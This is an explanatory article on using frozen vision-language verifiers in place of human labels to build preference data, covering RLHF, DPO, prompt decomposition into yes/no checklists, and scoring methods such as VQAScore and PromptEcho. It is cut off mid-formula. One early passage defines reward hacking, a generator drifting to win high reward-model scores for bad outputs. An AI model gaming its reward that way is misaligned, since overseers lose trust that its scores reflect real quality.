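# Using an AI Verifier Instead of Human Labels to Build Preference Data

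## What is preference data, and what changes when an AI labels it?

Preference data is a set of comparisons. Each entry holds a prompt, two outputs a generative model produced for it, and a label showing which output is better. Developers use this data to tune models that generate text, images or videos, usually after the model has learned the basics of its task from a large set of examples. At first, people supplied the labels. Some projects now have a second AI model check each output against the prompt's requirements, and they derive the labels from its answers. The model being trained is called the generator, and the model or program that checks the outputs is called the verifier.

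Each entry in preference data is a preference pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer, so it is the chosen output and the Zuma answer is the rejected one. The comparison does not record why. The person may have cared about the right name, liked the fuller sentence, or both.

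Comparisons became popular because they take little effort. Most readers can pick the better of two summaries much faster than they could write a good one.

### From comparisons to a trained generator

The classic way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual sequence. Developers start with a generator already trained on good example answers. They sample two outputs for each of many prompts and ask human labelers to pick the one they prefer. They then train a reward model, a separate network that scores a single output for a given prompt, to give chosen outputs higher scores than rejected ones. Finally, the generator produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the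 generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

A penalty keeps the generator close to its starting point during that last step. The reward model is reliable only for outputs that resemble the ones people compared, and a generator that drifts far from them can get high scores for bad outputs, a failure called reward hacking. RLHF is also now just one stage of training among several. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, places it alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

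Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two outputs, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The score of an output is $r(x,y)$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An output that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Developers look for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

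The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave every probability unchanged. A reward model's score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score. The basic model also assumes that all labelers share one scale of values. Liu and colleagues point out that real labelers differ in expertise, attention and taste, and that ignoring this can bias the reward model.

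### Direct preference optimization

RLHF takes a lot of memory to run. The classic version needs four models in memory at once, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* by Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024). Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs only two, the generator and a frozen copy of it from before training.

DPO gets rid of the separate reward model with a piece of algebra. For any given reward, the best generator under the RLHF penalty has a known form: it takes the starting model's probability for each output and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Turning that relation around expresses the reward through the generator's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and is hopelessly expensive to calculate. But Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two outputs for the same prompt,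 so the expensive term cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. In each pair, $y_w$ is the chosen output (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the generator, with parameters $\theta$, produces output $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the unchanging copy. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the generator close to that copy, and a common value is 0.1.

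The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely an output has become since training began. At the start, it equals 1 for every output, so the loss for every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen output and halves that of the rejected one, the loss for that pair falls to about 0.63 when $\beta = 0.1$. Pairs that the generator still ranks in the wrong order get more weight in the update.

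Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. This makes the probability of a finished picture impractical to compute. Diffusion-DPO, Wallace and colleagues' adaptation of DPO, instead uses the generator's error in predicting the noise mixed into a picture. A smaller error stands for a higher probability, as Du, Gong and colleagues explain in *Reg-DPO* (2025). Training then improves the prediction more for chosen pictures than for rejected ones (*Inversion-DPO*, 2025, gives the derivation).

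Neither version of the loss depends on who made the comparison or whether it was right. Swapping the labels on a pair makes the same formula push the generator the other way. When an AI supplies the preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an approach that Constitutional AI made prominent in 2022. Liu and colleagues describe the change as replacing the probability that a human prefers an output with an AI's estimate of that probability. The training procedure can stay the same, but the quality of the labels matters a good deal, perhaps more with DPO than with RLHF. Xiao and colleagues describe DPO as highly sensitive to noisy pairs because it lacks the separate reward model that can smooth out some of the noise.

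### Why developers want to replace human labels

Human labels take time and money, and video is the clearest example. In work by Du and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, professional annotators needed about 10 days to label 9,788 pairs of five-second videos. They spent about 20 seconds on each video, or roughly 109 hours in total. Yet the researchers counted only 10.9% of the data as high-quality pairs, with a strong winner and a clear difference between the two videos.

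One method avoids the need for a labeler by using real footage as the chosen video and the generator's imitation of it as the rejected one. This requires a stock of suitable real videos, and it cannot rank two generated videos against each other. An AI verifier can compare generated videos directly and label new outputs as the generator changes, without hiring more people.

Another reason to use an AI labeler is that long prompts contain more requirements than a person voting on a whole picture is likely to check. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 310 difficult prompts from real users of image generators. The prompts average about 430 words, and each breaks down into about 30 yes/no questions. Testing eleven image generators once on this set takes around 100,000 answers, which a vision-language model provided.

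### What the verifier is

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Given a photograph and the question "Is the bicycle red?", it can reply "yes" or "no". *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into three parts. A visual encoder converts the image into lists of numbers, often by cutting it into patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels. A language model processes the question and writes the answer. A fusion mechanism connects the two so that the language model can use the visual information.

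A frozen verifier's parameters do not change while the generator trains, so its standard of judgment and its blind spots stay the same. Freezing has a practical limit when the verifier is a commercial service. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) used two of Google's Gemini models as frozen verifiers and notes that the behavior of such closed models may change between versions.

A verifier and a reward model both turn an image and a prompt into a number, and they can even use the same underlying network, so they are easy to confuse. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built both from one VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. For the reward model, they trained the VLM on about 5 million human votes from Arena, a platform where people compare the outputs of competing models. The reward model captures overall visual quality,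 composition and aesthetics, but does not explicitly check whether an image follows its prompt. For the verifier, they gave the VLM a checklist of yes/no questions for each prompt (182,000 questions over 10,000 prompts) and used the share of "yes" answers as the score.

A checklist score of 0.9 means the verifier judged that the image met nine in ten conditions, and anyone can look up which ones it failed. A reward model's score has no such breakdown. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) criticizes reward models for compressing many kinds of preference into one number that is hard to interpret.

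They also have different effects on a generator. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for 1,000 steps on a single reward model, HPSv3. The HPSv3 score rose by 33%. Faithfulness, or how fully an image follows its prompt, fell by about 14% on their checklist, even though the human comparisons behind HPSv3 covered prompt-following as well as looks. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 8% but did not improve the scores that track human taste. A checklist can test whether a bicycle is red, but an image that meets every condition can still be ugly, so a verifier of this kind takes over only part of what human labelers do.

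People have used automatic checks for some time in mathematics and programming, where a program can often establish whether an answer is right. A VLM verifier applies the same idea but is less reliable. Even when the condition is definite, a learned model judges whether the image meets it, and that model can be wrong.

### What the verifier checks

In some projects, the output being judged is an image or a video, and the prompt sets the standard. *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints* (2026) generated two videos for each of 10,000 captions and used a system built on the VLM Qwen3-VL to mark which of the two better followed everyday physics.

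In others, the output is text about an image, and the image is part of the evidence. The generator in Lin's experiments is itself a VLM that gives four answers to a question about a picture. A frozen verifier scores each answer without access to the correct one. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen output, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected output. *LoV3D* (2026) applies the same rule to four candidate texts about a brain scan.

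The difference affects how well anyone can measure the verifier's mistakes. Lin used exam-style questions with an answer key, so the errors were easy to count afterwards. A newly generated picture has no answer key, so somebody has to look at it to check the verifier's judgment.

### How to count its mistakes

For the prompt "two cats beside a red bicycle", a verifier might check the condition "Are there two cats?" If the picture shows one cat and the verifier answers yes, that is a false positive. If the picture shows two cats, one half hidden behind a wheel, and the verifier answers no, that is a false negative. The terms also apply to whole outputs, where a false positive means the verifier passed a wrong output and a false negative means it failed a correct one.

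Training uses pairs, however, and an error on one condition may not change which output wins. A verifier that miscounts the cats in both pictures in the same way can still rank the pair correctly. Lin reports two further measures that describe the labels after the pairs are formed.

Chosen precision is the share of chosen outputs that are correct. If a verifier labels ten pairs for the cat prompt, and six of the chosen pictures show two cats beside a red bicycle, chosen precision is 0.6.

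A preference reversal is a pair with its labels swapped, so that the picture with one cat is chosen and the correct picture, with two, is rejected. Of the four bad choices in the example, perhaps one is a reversal. In the other three, neither picture was correct, so the verifier could not have chosen correctly. Chosen precision therefore cannot exceed the share of prompts for which the generator produced at least one correct output, and a low figure may reflect a weak generator as much as an inaccurate verifier.

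## How is a prompt turned into conditions that can be checked?

Decomposition turns a prompt into a list of conditions for a verifier to check. The decomposer, usually a language model, writes the list from the prompt's text alone, before the generator has made any image. The verifier then checks every output for that prompt against the same list, including any mistakes in it. Researchers developed the best-known early versions in 2023 to improve how they graded image generators.

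### TIFA: questions with known answers

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method for checking text summaries, in which researchers ask questions about a summary and see whether the full text gives the same answers. TIFA compares a picture with its prompt in a similar way. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, writes questions whose answers follow from the prompt. Another model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of its answers that match those from the prompt.

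Given the prompt "A photo of three dogs", GPT-3 first picks out the elements "photo", "three" and "dogs". It puts each into one of 12 categories, such as animal, color or counting, and writes two questions about it. For "three", the questions are "are there three dogs?", with the expected answer yes, and "how many dogs are there?", with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4. GPT-3 does all this in a single run, imitating 15 examples that the researchers wrote by hand.

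Some of the questions are flawed, so TIFA filters them. UnifiedQA, a model that answers questions about text, reads the prompt and answers each question twice, once from the choices and once in its own words. TIFA keeps the question only if UnifiedQA picks the same answer GPT-3 gave and its free answer uses nearly the same words as GPT-3's. For "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", GPT-3 wrote "What type of place is this?" twice, once with the answer "beach" and once with "ocean". UnifiedQA's free answer can't closely match both, so TIFA keeps at most one copy.

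People checked 1,000 question-answer pairs after filtering and found 7 unreasonable. But the filter can only delete pairs, so if GPT-3 doesn't generate a question about the ocean, no later step adds it.

### Davidsonian Scene Graph: questions that depend on each other

In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), a team that included two of TIFA's authors, describe problems with the questions used by TIFA and similar systems. A "no" to "is there a blue motorcycle?" could mean that the motorcycle is missing or that it is the wrong color. Asking both "is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" counts the same fact twice. The answers can also contradict each other. For the prompt "A car playing soccer", a model answered that the picture contained no car, and then that the car was playing soccer.

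Their method, DSG, takes its name from the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on meaning inspired the idea of breaking a sentence into atomic propositions. An atomic proposition is a statement that is true or false of the picture and that nobody can split into smaller statements of that kind. DSG finds these propositions in three steps, each with its own call to a language model:

1. The model lists the facts in the prompt. A fact may concern an object, an attribute of an object, a relation between two objects, or the whole picture (bright lighting, for example).
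2. It rewrites each fact as a yes/no question.
3. It records which questions depend on which others. "Is the motorcycle blue?" depends on "Is there a motorcycle?", because the color question makes sense only if there is a motorcycle.

Doing everything in one call worked less well. Separate calls let the researchers show the model more than 20 worked examples for each step, compared with fewer than 10 for the combined task.

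Applied to the prompt "two red mugs to the left of a blue bowl", the method gives six conditions:

| Condition | Kind of fact | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a mug? | object | nothing |
| Are there two mugs? | attribute (count) | a mug being present |
| Are the mugs red? | attribute (color) | a mug being present |
| Is there a bowl? | object | nothing |
| Is the bowl blue? | attribute (color) | a bowl being present |
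| Are the mugs to the left of the bowl? | relation | a mug and a bowl both being present |

In a graph of these questions, the mug question has arrows to the questions about number and color, and the bowl question has an arrow to the question about its color. Both have an arrow to the question about position. The arrows never form a loop, so a verifier can start with the questions about the objects and follow the arrows to the rest.

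Suppose the generator draws two red mugs on a blue tablecloth and forgets the bowl. The verifier answers "yes" to the three mug questions and "no" to "Is there a bowl?" DSG then records "no" for the bowl's color and position without asking, so the picture meets three of the six conditions. Without this rule, the verifier might well answer "yes" to "Is the bowl blue?" because of the tablecloth, raising the count to four. The TIFA study's instructions similarly told human raters to treat an object's attributes and activities as missing whenever the object was missing.

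Cho and colleagues tested the rule using PaLI, a VLM from Google, to answer the questions. PaLI's answers matched those of human raters 65.2% of the time without the dependencies and 73.8% with them. But the correlation between a picture's total score and the 1-to-5 rating people gave it barely changed, from 0.570 to 0.571. Preference labels depend on how whole pictures rank, so the dependencies may help less with labeling than with identifying specific errors in a picture.

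### What current systems have kept

Atomic yes/no questions and dependencies are still in use in late 2026. For the training recipe that pairs a checklist with a reward model, Ban and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, decompose each prompt. Their instructions are consistent with DSG. They ask for one visual fact per question, nothing the prompt does not mention or imply, and questions about an object's existence before questions about its attributes. The method uses one call where DSG used three, and it drops TIFA's multiple-choice questions. The lists are also longer, with an average of 18 questions per prompt and 70 for one prompt, compared with about 6 per prompt in TIFA's benchmark.

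*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) also scores pictures by atomic questions, with the same kind of dependency rule. *GenPilot* (2025), which improves prompts rather than generators, first cuts a prompt into larger pieces covering objects, relationships and background, then writes yes/no questions about them. It also has a model describe the picture freely and compares the description with the prompt to catch discrepancies the questions missed. For *DynEval* (2026), Marjit, Baiju and colleagues trained small VLMs to both write and answer the questions, so the trained evaluator needs no outside language model.

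### What makes a condition good

A good condition is atomic, as the blue motorcycle example shows. Experts who reviewed the questions for 30 prompts judged 96.5% of DSG's questions atomic, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's. They found 97.5% of DSG's questions free of duplication, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's. TIFA has more duplicates partly because it is designed to generate two questions about each element.

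Splitting a prompt this finely can let errors through. For example, an image could show two white mugs to the left of a blue bowl and two red mugs to its right. A lenient verifier could answer yes to all six questions, because there are two mugs (and two more), some of the mugs are red, and some are to the left of the bowl. Yet the prompt asks for red mugs to the left of the bowl, and there are none. Asking "Are the red mugs to the left of the bowl?" would fix this. That question combines color and position, but if it depends on "Are the mugs red?", the verifier has already settled the color and only has to check the position.

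A condition should also be objective, meaning that people who look carefully at the same picture will agree on the answer. This is hard to achieve even for plain facts. In one example from Cho and colleagues, the verifier answered yes to whether a sign said "no dogs", but the human rater answered no because people had taken the question to mean that the sign should say *only* "no dogs". "Are there two mugs?" is ambiguous in the same way when the picture contains three.

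Finally, the prompt has to entail each condition, and the conditions together have to be complete. If the prompt asks for mugs without mentioning a table, the list shouldn't require a wooden table, because a picture without one can still follow the prompt. The conditions are complete if any picture that meets all of them also satisfies the prompt. Completeness can't be checked one condition at a time, because it depends on how the whole list compares with the whole prompt.

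### What resists being written as a condition

Questions about style and mood are easy to write but hard to answer consistently. Prompts from real users often ask for pictures that are "highly detailed", "elegant" or "8k". Cho and colleagues found that raters disagreed with both the verifier and one another on such questions. Some questions require knowledge that an average rater lacks, such as what counts as the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. PaLI's answers matched human ones on 84% of questions about color but only 21% of those about style. A current VLM would probably do better than a model from 2023, but a stronger verifier cannot settle questions that people disagree on.

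Prompts usually do not mention visual quality. A prompt for a picture of a woman, for example, rarely specifies five fingers on each hand, so a decomposer that uses only the prompt will not ask about fingers. Marjit and colleagues write questions about prompt-following from the prompt in the usual way. For quality, their evaluator lists the objects and relations it finds in the generated picture and writes questions about whether each looks realistic and intact. Two pictures made from the same prompt may therefore get different questions, which loses the advantage of a fixed list. Ban and colleagues instead use the reward model trained on human votes to judge overall appeal.

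A list of things that should be present also misses unwanted additions. If the mugs and the bowl are right, the picture passes even with a parrot on the table. Ban and colleagues therefore wrote a second list, of about 26,000 questions, to check for violations of explicit prohibitions and for unrequested content. Whether an addition is a fault depends on the prompt. The prompt "top down pixel trader space ship with no background" rules out most additions, while "cat in red moccasins" leaves the rest of the scene open. A language model sorted the 10,000 training prompts into strict, neutral and open, and the second list counted toward the reward only for the strict ones (about 3,100).

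Some researchers have gone back to writing conditions by hand for the hardest prompts. *TIIF-Bench* (2025) did so for prompts like those professional designers write, on the grounds that they contain complex real-world constraints and assumptions.

### Errors made before any image exists

A decomposer can omit a condition, invent one, or write an unclear one. To see how often this happened with DSG, Cho and colleagues compared its questions with facts people had extracted from the same prompts. In a manual check of 30 prompts, the questions covered every fact, and 92.2% of the questions matched a fact. GPT-3.5 then checked all 160 prompts. By its count, the questions covered 96.0% of the facts, and 98.3% of the questions matched one.

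Many of the mismatches came from different readings of the prompt. For "A table topped with bags of luggage and purses", DSG generated a question about whether the purses were on the table, which the human annotators had left implicit. For two wheels "one behind the other", it generated separate questions about the front and back wheels, while the annotators had treated the pair as one thing. A more serious case was a group of giraffes "in their enclosure". DSG turned "their" into a question about whether the enclosure belonged to the giraffes, which can't be determined from a picture.

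The automatic check for duplicate questions can make mistakes. When GPT-3.5 checked the questions for "an ostrich standing on a couch", it flagged "Is the ostrich standing?" and "Is the ostrich on the couch?" as the same question, even though an ostrich can also sit on a couch.

These results also come from short prompts, and longer lists of questions are more likely to contain an error. If a decomposer got one question in 20 wrong, independently each time, a list of 6 would contain at least one bad question about 26% of the time, and a list of 18 about 60% of the time.

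More recent work has mostly measured decomposition indirectly, and it suggests that the choice of decomposer matters a lot. Tu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation for Text-to-image Generation*, compared MiniCPM-V-2.6, a small open VLM, with the much stronger GPT-4o. When the small model had to work out what to check, it sometimes refused, left things out or repeated itself. Given "A white kitchen sink filled with dishes and eating utensils", it listed salt, pepper, herbs and a brown wooden egg bowl, none of which the prompt mentions, and then listed "spoon" repeatedly. When GPT-4o supplied the list, the small model's scores tracked human judgments about as well as GPT-4o's did. The small model's main weakness was in reading the prompt, so a project on a budget could keep it as the verifier and pay for a better decomposer.

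Strong decomposers still disagree with one another. When Ban and colleagues had a second model redo the decomposition for *Arena-T2I Hard*, the two versions agreed only moderately about how eleven generators compared on any one prompt (an average correlation of 0.67). Two of the researchers labeled 400 prompts by strictness and compared their labels with the language model's. They disagreed with the model on 20 of the 120 prompts it had called strict, so one in six would have faced a ban on additions that the prompt's writer probably did not intend. The model also missed 22 of the 122 prompts that the researchers considered strict.

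As with a verifier's mistakes, a faulty condition changes how a pair ranks only if the two outputs differ on it. If the decomposer omits the question about position, a picture with the mugs on the wrong side of the bowl ties with a correct one. Invented conditions can be worse because they can cause a preference reversal. If the decomposer adds "Is there a table?" and "Is the table wooden?" to the six mug-and-bowl conditions, a correct picture with no table meets 6 of 8, while a picture with a wooden table and the mugs on the wrong side meets 7. The incorrect picture ranks higher even though the verifier answered every question correctly.

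### Does decomposition ask the wrong questions?

In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) argue that decomposition breaks down on prompts whose meaning depends on how the parts fit together, such as "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily". When DSG used ChatGPT to decompose this prompt, it produced questions that the researchers call nonsensical, such as "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?". Their own method, VQAScore, skips decomposition and asks a VLM whether the picture shows the entire prompt. Lin uses the same example in a later article for a wider audience, *VQAScore* (2024), and calls decomposition "error-prone".

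The prompt requires two people, so "Is there another person?" is reasonable to check. But the questions don't link each expression to a particular person. If the caller is angry and the person sitting down is happy, the picture still contains a phone call, a second person, a happy face and an angry one. Each question can get a "yes" even though the expressions are swapped from what the user wanted.

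The researchers tested this on Winoground, where each example has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A method gets full credit for an example only if it matches both captions and both pictures correctly. With the same VLM (InstructBLIP) answering the questions, DSG got full credit on 14.0% of examples and VQAScore on 28.5%. Random guessing would get 16.7%. DSG may have done worse than chance because counting yes answers produces many ties, which earn no credit on Winoground.

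Bad questions can't explain the whole gap. LLaVA-1.5, another VLM in the study, answered yes to 80% of the DSG questions whose correct answer was no, an error that even perfect questions would not have fixed. The gap was also much smaller on ordinary prompts. On DrawBench, a collection of prompts for testing image generators, DSG scored 78.8 and VQAScore 82.2 when both used LLaVA-1.5. These scores measure how well each method separated matching pictures from non-matching ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

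A graph can represent the phone prompt correctly if the decomposer words the questions well. The first question could be "Is someone talking on the phone?", followed, if the answer is yes, by "Is the person on the phone happy?" The next questions could be whether a different person is sitting and, if so, whether that person is angry. Each mood question identifies a person by a fact the verifier has already confirmed, so swapping the two moods would change the answers. A graph doesn't guarantee such wording, because DSG used one and still produced the questions that the critics quote. Decomposers much stronger than the ChatGPT of 2023 may word the questions better, but the evidence that they avoid this particular mistake is still indirect.

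Another partial remedy in current systems is to show the verifier the full prompt along with each question, as Ban and colleagues do, so that a phrase such as "another person" has something to refer to. But Tu and colleagues warn that a model that knows the prompt asked for a black cat may answer "black" when asked about the cat's color, whatever the picture shows. They have the model describe the picture and answer the questions first, and compare its answers with the prompt only afterward.

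The two approaches can also be combined. GenEval 2, a benchmark that Marjit and colleagues discuss in their survey of evaluators, uses separate questions for the parts of a prompt. It also follows VQAScore in using the model's probability for an answer instead of a yes or no.

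## How does a frozen model score an output?

Once the decomposer has listed the conditions, the verifier scores each picture. A frozen VLM can answer "yes" or "no", or a developer can use the probability it assigned to "yes". The VLM can also write a grade, or choose between two pictures shown together. Some methods combine answers about separate conditions, while others ask once about the whole prompt. These choices can change which picture wins, even with the same VLM and pictures.

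### Written answers and probabilities

A VLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then usually writes one of the most likely. Suppose the question is "Is the bowl blue?" and "yes" gets a probability of 0.95 for a bright blue bowl and 0.55 for a greenish one. The written answer is probably "yes" both times, but we can tell from the probabilities that the first bowl is the better match.

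*DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared counting yes/no answers with averaging the probabilities of "yes", using the same questions and Qwen3.5-27B, an open VLM. On Winoground, the test with reordered captions, counting earned full credit on 48.5% of examples and averaging earned it on 64.8%. The gain was smaller on GenAI-Bench, a collection of generated pictures that people rated from 1 to 5, where averaging raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.513 to 0.546.

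Not every commercial service lets developers read a model's probabilities. For open VLMs, *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) describes a method that traces the probability of the desired answer back through the frozen VLM and adjusts the image generator to raise it. The method needs no preference pairs and takes at most three minutes on one graphics processor, but each run teaches the generator only one prompt and question.

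### Grades

A developer can also ask the model for a grade, say from 1 to 5. Suppose a VLM gives each of two pictures a 0.6 probability of grade 4. The remaining 0.4 is on grade 5 for the first picture and on grade 3 for the second. The most likely grade is 4 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using the average grade with using the most likely grade for models that judge text. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, largely because the most likely grade often produced ties. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o tied 17% of pairs and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B tied 35%. In those tied pairs, the average still picked the better text about 70% of the time. On a 99-point scale, the models still tied 20% and 24% of pairs, respectively.

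Asking a model to write an explanation before grading often lowered accuracy. After an explanation, the model usually put almost all its probability on one grade, so averaging over the possible grades added little information. With averaged grades, Llama's accuracy was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one. These are older models and the task was text, so the effect may differ in size for current VLMs.

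The grading scale also affects the scores. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) uses grades from 0 to 100 because, in the paper's manual tests, models gave perfect scores more readily on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Direct comparison

A preference pair needs only a winner, so the VLM can compare the two pictures directly instead of grading each one separately. *GenArena* (2026) reports that direct comparison consistently beat separate grading for open VLMs on images, image editing and video. In editing, an off-the-shelf VLM with 8 billion parameters did better by comparing than a specialized 72-billion-parameter reward model did by grading.

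However, the answer can depend on which option comes first. In *VisionQ* (2026), VLMs chose the best of several outputs from computer vision methods. When researchers changed the order of the options, six VLMs made the same choice in every order on 20.4% to 64.7% of questions, compared with 13.8% for random guessing. Averaging over the orders barely changed overall accuracy, so a benchmark score can look stable even when many individual labels depend on the order. Wang and colleagues deal with order dependence by asking in both orders and averaging the results.

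Comparing each pair in both orders doubles the number of evaluations, which already grows quickly with the number of outputs. *Think Before You Score* (2026) states that grading $G$ outputs separately takes $G$ evaluations, while comparing every pair once takes $G(G-1)/2$. For eight pictures, that is 8 evaluations against 28, or 56 in both orders. A choice between two pictures also doesn't record which conditions each one failed.

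Some tasks have a correct picture that the verifier can compare with the output. In *OmniVerifier-C1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image editor to solve mazes, Sudoku grids and similar puzzles. Showing the verifier the solution raised the editor's later score on ordinary mazes from 67.8 to 85.3, because the verifier no longer had to solve the maze itself. An open-ended prompt, such as one for two mugs and a bowl, has many correct pictures, so there is no single solution to show the verifier.

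### Asking about the whole prompt

VQAScore, the method that Lin and colleagues proposed as an alternative to decomposition, puts the whole prompt into one question. For the mugs, the question is: Does this figure show "two red mugs to the left of a blue bowl"? Please answer yes or no. The score is the probability of "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore}(x, c) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid x, q(c))$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $c$ is the prompt, and $q(c)$ is the question made from the prompt. For a video, the method averages the scores of individual frames, and four frames were enough for nearly the best result.

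Ramos and colleagues again compared VQAScore with decomposition, using Qwen3.5-27B. The first two columns below show correlations with human ratings, and the last two show accuracy on Winoground and NegBench. On NegBench, the verifier must pick the correct caption out of four, some of which say that something is absent.

| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | Winoground | NegBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
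| DSG (yes/no answers) | 0.549 | 0.673 | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Average probability of "yes" per question | 0.546 | 0.762 | 64.8% | 19.1% |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 74.5% | 86.9% |

VQAScore is still clearly more accurate than decomposition on Winoground, though both have improved a lot since 2024. DSG did poorly partly because of its questions. In a separate test of DEPICT's decomposed score, writing questions directly from the full caption, instead of first breaking it into separate facts as DSG does, raised Winoground accuracy from 44.8% to 65.8%. On TIFA160, which has shorter and simpler prompts, averaging over separate questions did slightly better than VQAScore.

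The NegBench column shows a flaw in counting "yes" answers. If the prompt is "a kitchen with no people", a decomposer may generate the question "Are there people?" The right answer for a correct picture is "no", so the picture loses the point. The question "Is the kitchen free of people?" would avoid this, but only if the decomposer phrased every negation that way. VQAScore avoids the problem because its single question contains the "no".

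DEPICT has the VLM answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt alone. The score for a question is the probability that the two answers agree:

$$a = p_{\text{image}}\,p_{\text{text}} + n_{\text{image}}\,n_{\text{text}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of "yes" and $n$ the probability of "no". Suppose the prompt makes "no" 98% likely and a picture of an empty kitchen makes it 95% likely. The question then scores about 0.93, where counting "yes" would have given it 0.05. The weakness is that one VLM gives both answers, so an assumption it brings to both can look like agreement.

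DEPICT then averages this decomposed score with VQAScore. The two scores disagreed about which picture was better in 19% of GenAI-Bench pairs. In those pairs, VQAScore was right 53% of the time and the decomposed score 47%. Their average was right 60% of the time, which is still not much better than chance.

### PromptEcho

PromptEcho asks no question about whether the picture is right. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, give a frozen VLM the picture and an instruction such as "Describe this image in detail". They then measure how well the VLM would have predicted the original prompt as its description:

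$$R(x,c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t=1}^{|c|} \log p(c_t \mid c_{<t}, x, q)$$

The prompt has $|c|$ tokens, $c_t$ is the token at position $t$, $c_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $q$ is the instruction. The VLM processes the picture and prompt once without generating any text, and the method reads off the probability of each prompt token.

In the mug prompt, a VLM shown a blue bowl might give the word "blue" a probability of 0.6 after "two red mugs to the left of a". Shown a white bowl, it might give 0.05. The logarithms differ by about 2.5, so if the prompt has ten tokens, the white bowl lowers the average log probability by about 0.25. Words such as "of" are easy to predict from the surrounding text whatever the picture shows, so they have little effect on the ranking. In a prompt of 300 tokens, the same mistake would lower the average by only about 0.008, and small differences elsewhere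 could more easily hide it.

The researchers used the score to train Z-Image, an open image generator, with reinforcement learning. A separate model then compared pictures from the trained and original versions. The trained version won 61.5% of comparisons and lost 34.7%. When the same VLM supplied written grades instead of the score, the trained version won 28.0% and lost 31.3%, so training did not improve the generator. The VLM had often given every picture for a prompt the same grade, so the generator could not learn from those grades which pictures were better.

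This is good evidence against written grades, but the experiment did not include VQAScore or a checklist, so it can't show that PromptEcho is better than either. The conditions also favored PromptEcho, because the VLM that scored the pictures had written the training prompts in response to the same instruction, and the test prompts came from the same source. But the generator also improved on outside benchmarks, including a rise from 0.75 to 0.82 on GenEval.

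PromptEcho could rank pictures for preference pairs, though the researchers did not use it that way. Its score would not show which condition a rejected picture had failed. The researchers also expect the score to be less precise when judging a picture takes several steps of reasoning, because the VLM writes out no reasoning.

### Combining the answers

A checklist produces one answer per condition, and a rule has to combine them. Let $y_k$ be 1 if the verifier says condition $k$ is met and 0 if not, for $K$ conditions:

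$$S_{\text{share}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k y_k, \qquad S_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k y_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad S_{\text{all}} = \prod_k y_k$$

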